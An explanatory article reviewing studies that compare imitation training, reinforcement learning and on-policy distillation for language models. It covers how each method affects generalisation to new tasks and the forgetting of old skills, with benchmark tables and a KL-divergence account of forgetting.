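Training a model on chess puzzles or proofs is more useful if it also helps with other tasks, and if the model keeps the skills it already had. Researchers call improvement on other tasks generalisation and the loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

The usual view is that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Chu, Zhai and colleagues tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) by training an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changing the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The researchers also changed the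 images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities. Both methods used the same amount of computation and started from the same model, which had already had some imitation training.

| Change between training and test | Before | After imitation | After outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards described in text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (cards shown in a picture) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
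| Directions (streets described in text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions (streets shown in pictures) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means the model kept giving compass directions when the task required "left" and "right". With the new card values, outcome feedback added only about three points, so most of the gap comes from imitation damaging an ability the model already had. Much of the apparent improvement in generalisation in this study is therefore reduced forgetting.

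The gain from outcome feedback also depended on how many times the model could revise an answer after the verifier rejected it. With new card values, the gain was 6.0 points with up to ten checks but only 0.5 points with one. Outcome feedback failed completely without prior imitation training, because the model's rambling responses were impossible to score. It also failed to repair a model that had already had too much imitation training.

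Later work suggests that the result depends on how developers carry out imitation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that when a model imitates long reasoning traces, its performance in other subjects can fall before recovering and improving. An experimenter who stops early would see only the fall. The quality of the traces and the strength of the base model also matter. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* found that a careful mixture of sources works much better than traces from a larger model alone. Imitation also generalised far better when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning did. If a model makes 8 attempts at each of 10,000 problems and half succeed, reinforcement learning uses 40,000 correct solutions, while an ordinary imitation dataset might have 10,000, one per problem. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering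 the examples to narrow the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning.

### When both methods see the same tasks

*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with GRPO on one collection of visual problems, including geometry, charts and science diagrams. The imitation training used about 50,000 correct traces from Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On four visual mathematics benchmarks, imitation raised the average of the weakest of four models from 30.3% to 33.0%, while GRPO, which had few successes to reinforce, raised it to 31.4%. The strongest model's average rose from 48.9% to 53.6% with imitation and to 54.2% with GRPO.

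Imitating 2,000 traces worked about as well as training with GRPO on 20,000 problems. But each trace, often written by a larger model, contains far more information than the final answer GRPO uses for each problem.

Neither method clearly generalised better. On five visual benchmarks that require little reasoning, the strongest model's score fell from 69.3% to 67.4% after imitation and to 67.1% after GRPO. On text-only benchmarks, imitation did slightly better than GRPO alone, but GRPO after imitation did at least as well as imitation alone. Yu, He and colleagues think imitation lowered scores only slightly because the traces came from the same model family as the students. Traces from a different source caused larger losses. The researchers also found that GRPO's training reward could keep rising while accuracy on new problems fell, and that imitation beforehand reduced this problem.

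Outcome feedback did much better than imitation in a study of abductive reasoning, or finding the explanation that best fits the evidence, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained models on tasks such as choosing the likelier cause of an event or supplying a missing fact, then tested them on 11 other tasks, including murder mysteries, medical questions and debugging. In the imitation runs, the models learned to copy synthetic explanations for the same training tasks.

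| Change in average accuracy on 11 new tasks | Qwen3-4B | 7B student of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |
| Outcome feedback | +5.9 points | +3.8 points |
| Outcome feedback on general reasoning problems | −0.8 points | −1.7 points |
| Outcome feedback plus scores for the reasoning | +8.2 points | +7.3 points |

Much of the difference between outcome feedback and imitation comes from one task, murder mysteries, on which outcome feedback raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 30 points. On the other ten tasks, outcome feedback raised the model's score by an average of only 1.1 points, while imitation lowered it by 0.8. Both models could already reason at length, so the synthetic explanations may have been worse than what the models would have written themselves.

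The choice of training tasks mattered as much as the signal, since outcome feedback on deductive and general reasoning problems made both models slightly worse. The best results came from adding scores for whether the reasoning covered the evidence and worked from it to the explanation. This suggests that feedback on reasoning can improve generalisation, although a judge model with about 120 billion parameters scored each chain of thought as a whole, not step by step.

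### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own attempts

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, following instructions and coding. A model that learns less of the new task may also forget less, so comparing one run of each method could mislead. They therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new-task and benchmark scores that each method reached.

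As the new task improved, old skills stayed nearly constant with GRPO but declined with imitation. The decline was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses in old skills. A robot model that learned to pick up a can showed a similar difference between the two methods. The GRPO runs included no penalty for drifting from the base model, so such a penalty can't explain why they preserved old skills better.

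To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues turned to a task small enough to repeat many times. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for any even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the base model on the new task:

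$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Forward KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model on new-task prompts, averaged over the base model's answers. When forgetting was plotted against this divergence, results for imitation and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the parameters had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71%. Developers can measure divergence during training without testing any old skills.

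Reinforcement learning produces less divergence from the base model because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a network is shown an even digit, and any even label counts as correct. It gives the label 4 a probability of 60%, the label 8 a probability of 20%, and odd labels the remaining 20%. If training removes the odd labels and keeps the proportions of the others, the probabilities become 75% for 4 and 25% for 8. The divergence from the base model, averaged over the trained network's answers, is −log 0.8 = 0.22. If the network instead imitates a dataset that always uses the label 8, the divergence is −log 0.2 = 1.61, although both networks are always correct.

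Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all policies that are always right, the one that diverges least from the base model keeps that model's correct answers in their original proportions. They also prove that policy gradients lead to the closest such policy, under conditions that real neural networks don't fully meet. The proofs average divergence over the trained model's answers, while the best predictor of forgetting averages it over the base model's. This difference matters little in practice, because the version in the proofs still accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting. A larger gap is that nobody has explained why divergence on a new task damages unrelated skills.

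### The reward, the density of feedback, or the source of the text?

Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in several ways that might reduce forgetting, including penalising wrong answers and training on the model's own text. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the source of the text mattered more than the penalties. A model trained on chemistry questions using only its own correct attempts, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that does penalise them. A model trained to contrast correct and incorrect answers from outside sources forgot about as much as one trained by ordinary imitation. The loss can't explain the difference either, because training on the model's own correct attempts uses the same loss as imitation.

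Even so, a model doesn't have to train on its own text to forget less. In the digit task, a network trained to imitate the correct labels that would cause the least divergence from the original model forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Imitating the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. A model's own attempts help limit forgetting mainly because they are usually close to what it already does.

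Dense feedback is another possible cause of forgetting, because imitation trains the model on every token, including those that reflect only the writer's style. Nie's small experiment on GSM8K, which used two other benchmarks to measure what the model retained, provides some evidence against this. The aggressive version of imitation used a high learning rate and five passes through the data.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
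|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Gentle imitation | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Aggressive imitation | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Distillation from the aggressively trained model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| Outcome feedback | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

Gentle imitation caused almost no forgetting, so dense feedback on text the model did not write is not always harmful. The distilled student also received dense feedback, from a damaged teacher, yet it surpassed that teacher on all three benchmarks. The student began each solution, the teacher continued it, and the student learned to imitate the continuation. Nie suggests that a teacher may do badly partly because its own text leads it into bad situations, yet still give useful guidance when it continues from the student's text. But when the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities, the student's GSM8K score fell to 4.0%.

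Nie also measured how far each model's text had drifted from the base model's. The drift was almost identical for three training methods, but the average loss on the two retention benchmarks was 6.4 points after aggressive imitation, 1.6 after distillation from the resulting model and 0.2 after outcome feedback. This seems to contradict the link between divergence and forgetting, but Nie's measure compared the words in the text, not the models' probabilities, and may have missed the relevant changes. The runs also involved a single small model, so they are a better reason to avoid relying on one measure of drift than to reject the link.

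The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* reports a similar result in coding, where the task was to fix a bug without changing anything else. On new types of bug, a teacher trained by imitation rewrote far too much, with an average edit score of 0.450, compared with 0.063 for a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. Yet students that learned from these teachers through distillation on the students' own attempts scored 0.059 and 0.055, respectively.

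The evidence on forgetting is weaker. On a general coding benchmark, the imitation-trained teacher scored 28.6% and its student 29.7%, while the other teacher scored 32.0% and its student 31.4%. Each student scored closer to its own teacher than to the other, so the choice of teacher may still affect how well a student retains old skills.

### What distilled students fail to learn

On-policy distillation gives the student dense feedback on its own text. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, found that it often fails to preserve old skills, which suggests that forgetting depends on more than the source of the text.

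One experiment began with a very small model pretrained on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations produced a teacher, which then taught a student, a fresh copy of the pretrained model. The student's gain was 93% to 96% of the teacher's on problems of 11 to 14 operations, but only 76% to 86% on problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither had trained on.

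The researchers then used GRPO to train specialists on three sets of mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-8B, and distilled them into student copies of the same model. In these and related experiments, students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on benchmarks close to the training data, but scored 2% to 16% below the starting model on harder competition problems. The specialists lost more on these harder problems, an average of 11.4 points compared with 8.6 for the students they taught individually. Outcome feedback can evidently cause considerable forgetting too, even within mathematics.

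The way the researchers grouped the benchmarks favours this result. They counted a benchmark as close to the training data only if every specialist kept more than 97% of the base model's score, and put the rest in the other group. But the groups also differ in difficulty, with GSM8K and MATH in the first and harder competitions in the second, and the students still got worse with a teacher that the researchers had not used to define the groups.

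That teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student at most of the competition problems. Its students reached 99% of its scores on the familiar benchmarks but fell 3.7% below the base model on the competitions. A good teacher has little chance to pass on advanced skills if the student only practises easy problems. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the GSM8K problems with more varied ones, the student beat the base model on all five benchmarks and matched the teacher's pass@8 on AIME. The new problems may have resembled those in the competitions, in which case the test was no longer far from the training data.

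Students also had trouble combining skills they had learned separately. One student, distilled from a coding teacher and a long-document teacher, improved at both skills but still scored 44% on coding questions about long documents, the same as before distillation. Its teachers scored 50% and 58% on those questions. Across three such combinations, students scored 18% to 24% lower than the best teacher.

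One remedy is to have the base model grade the student's attempts at some of the training problems. Wang, Zhou and colleagues added coding problems graded by the base model, while a specialist continued to grade the GSM8K problems. This raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the base model's, and lowered its GSM8K score by only 0.2 points. Scores also rose on five of the eight benchmarks outside the training data.

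### Learning one subject after another

Small losses can add up when a model learns several subjects in turn. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. They compared GRPO with self-distillation from a teacher given extra information.

Self-distillation learned faster at first, raising accuracy on AIME from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. But after all four subjects, the self-distilled model had fallen to 34.4% in mathematics and 9.9% in tool use, where the original model had scored 48.9%. It was also worse than the original model at logic and general knowledge. GRPO ended above the original model in every category. A version of self-distillation that updated the teacher at every step did worst, falling to nearly zero after the third subject.

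Self-distillation looked better when the model was trained on a single subject. After training only on science, the model scored 55.6% on AIME with self-distillation and 35.0% with GRPO. The higher score may come less from learning science than from reviving a general habit of careful reasoning, as seems to happen in other self-distillation experiments. Scores fell most on tasks moderately similar to the training subject. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such tasks are similar enough for training to affect them but too different to benefit.

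Both methods train on the model's own attempts, so the source of the text can't explain why one forgot so much more. The researchers attribute the difference to the training target. An outcome reward treats all correct solutions alike, so the model can keep the ones it already tends to produce. A teacher that has seen a particular solution may give higher probability to its wording, format or method, and training then moves the student towards these at every token, even if the student's own solution was equally good. They prove that the resulting divergence from the base model is at least the minimum needed to reach the same success rate.

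More feedback helps only if it is reliable. Grading the chain of thought as well as the answer improved results after training on tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format. But it made results worse after training on mathematics and science, where many chains of thought can lead to the same answer and some contain mistakes.

Updating the teacher only every ten steps instead of continuously raised the AIME score of a badly affected model from 34.4% to 55.0%. Undoing part of the training can also recover lost skills. For a model self-distilled on mathematics, keeping only the largest components of its parameter changes and halving them raised its score on logic puzzles from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the 81.6% it scored before that training, but lowered its AIME score from 56.4% to 50.2%.
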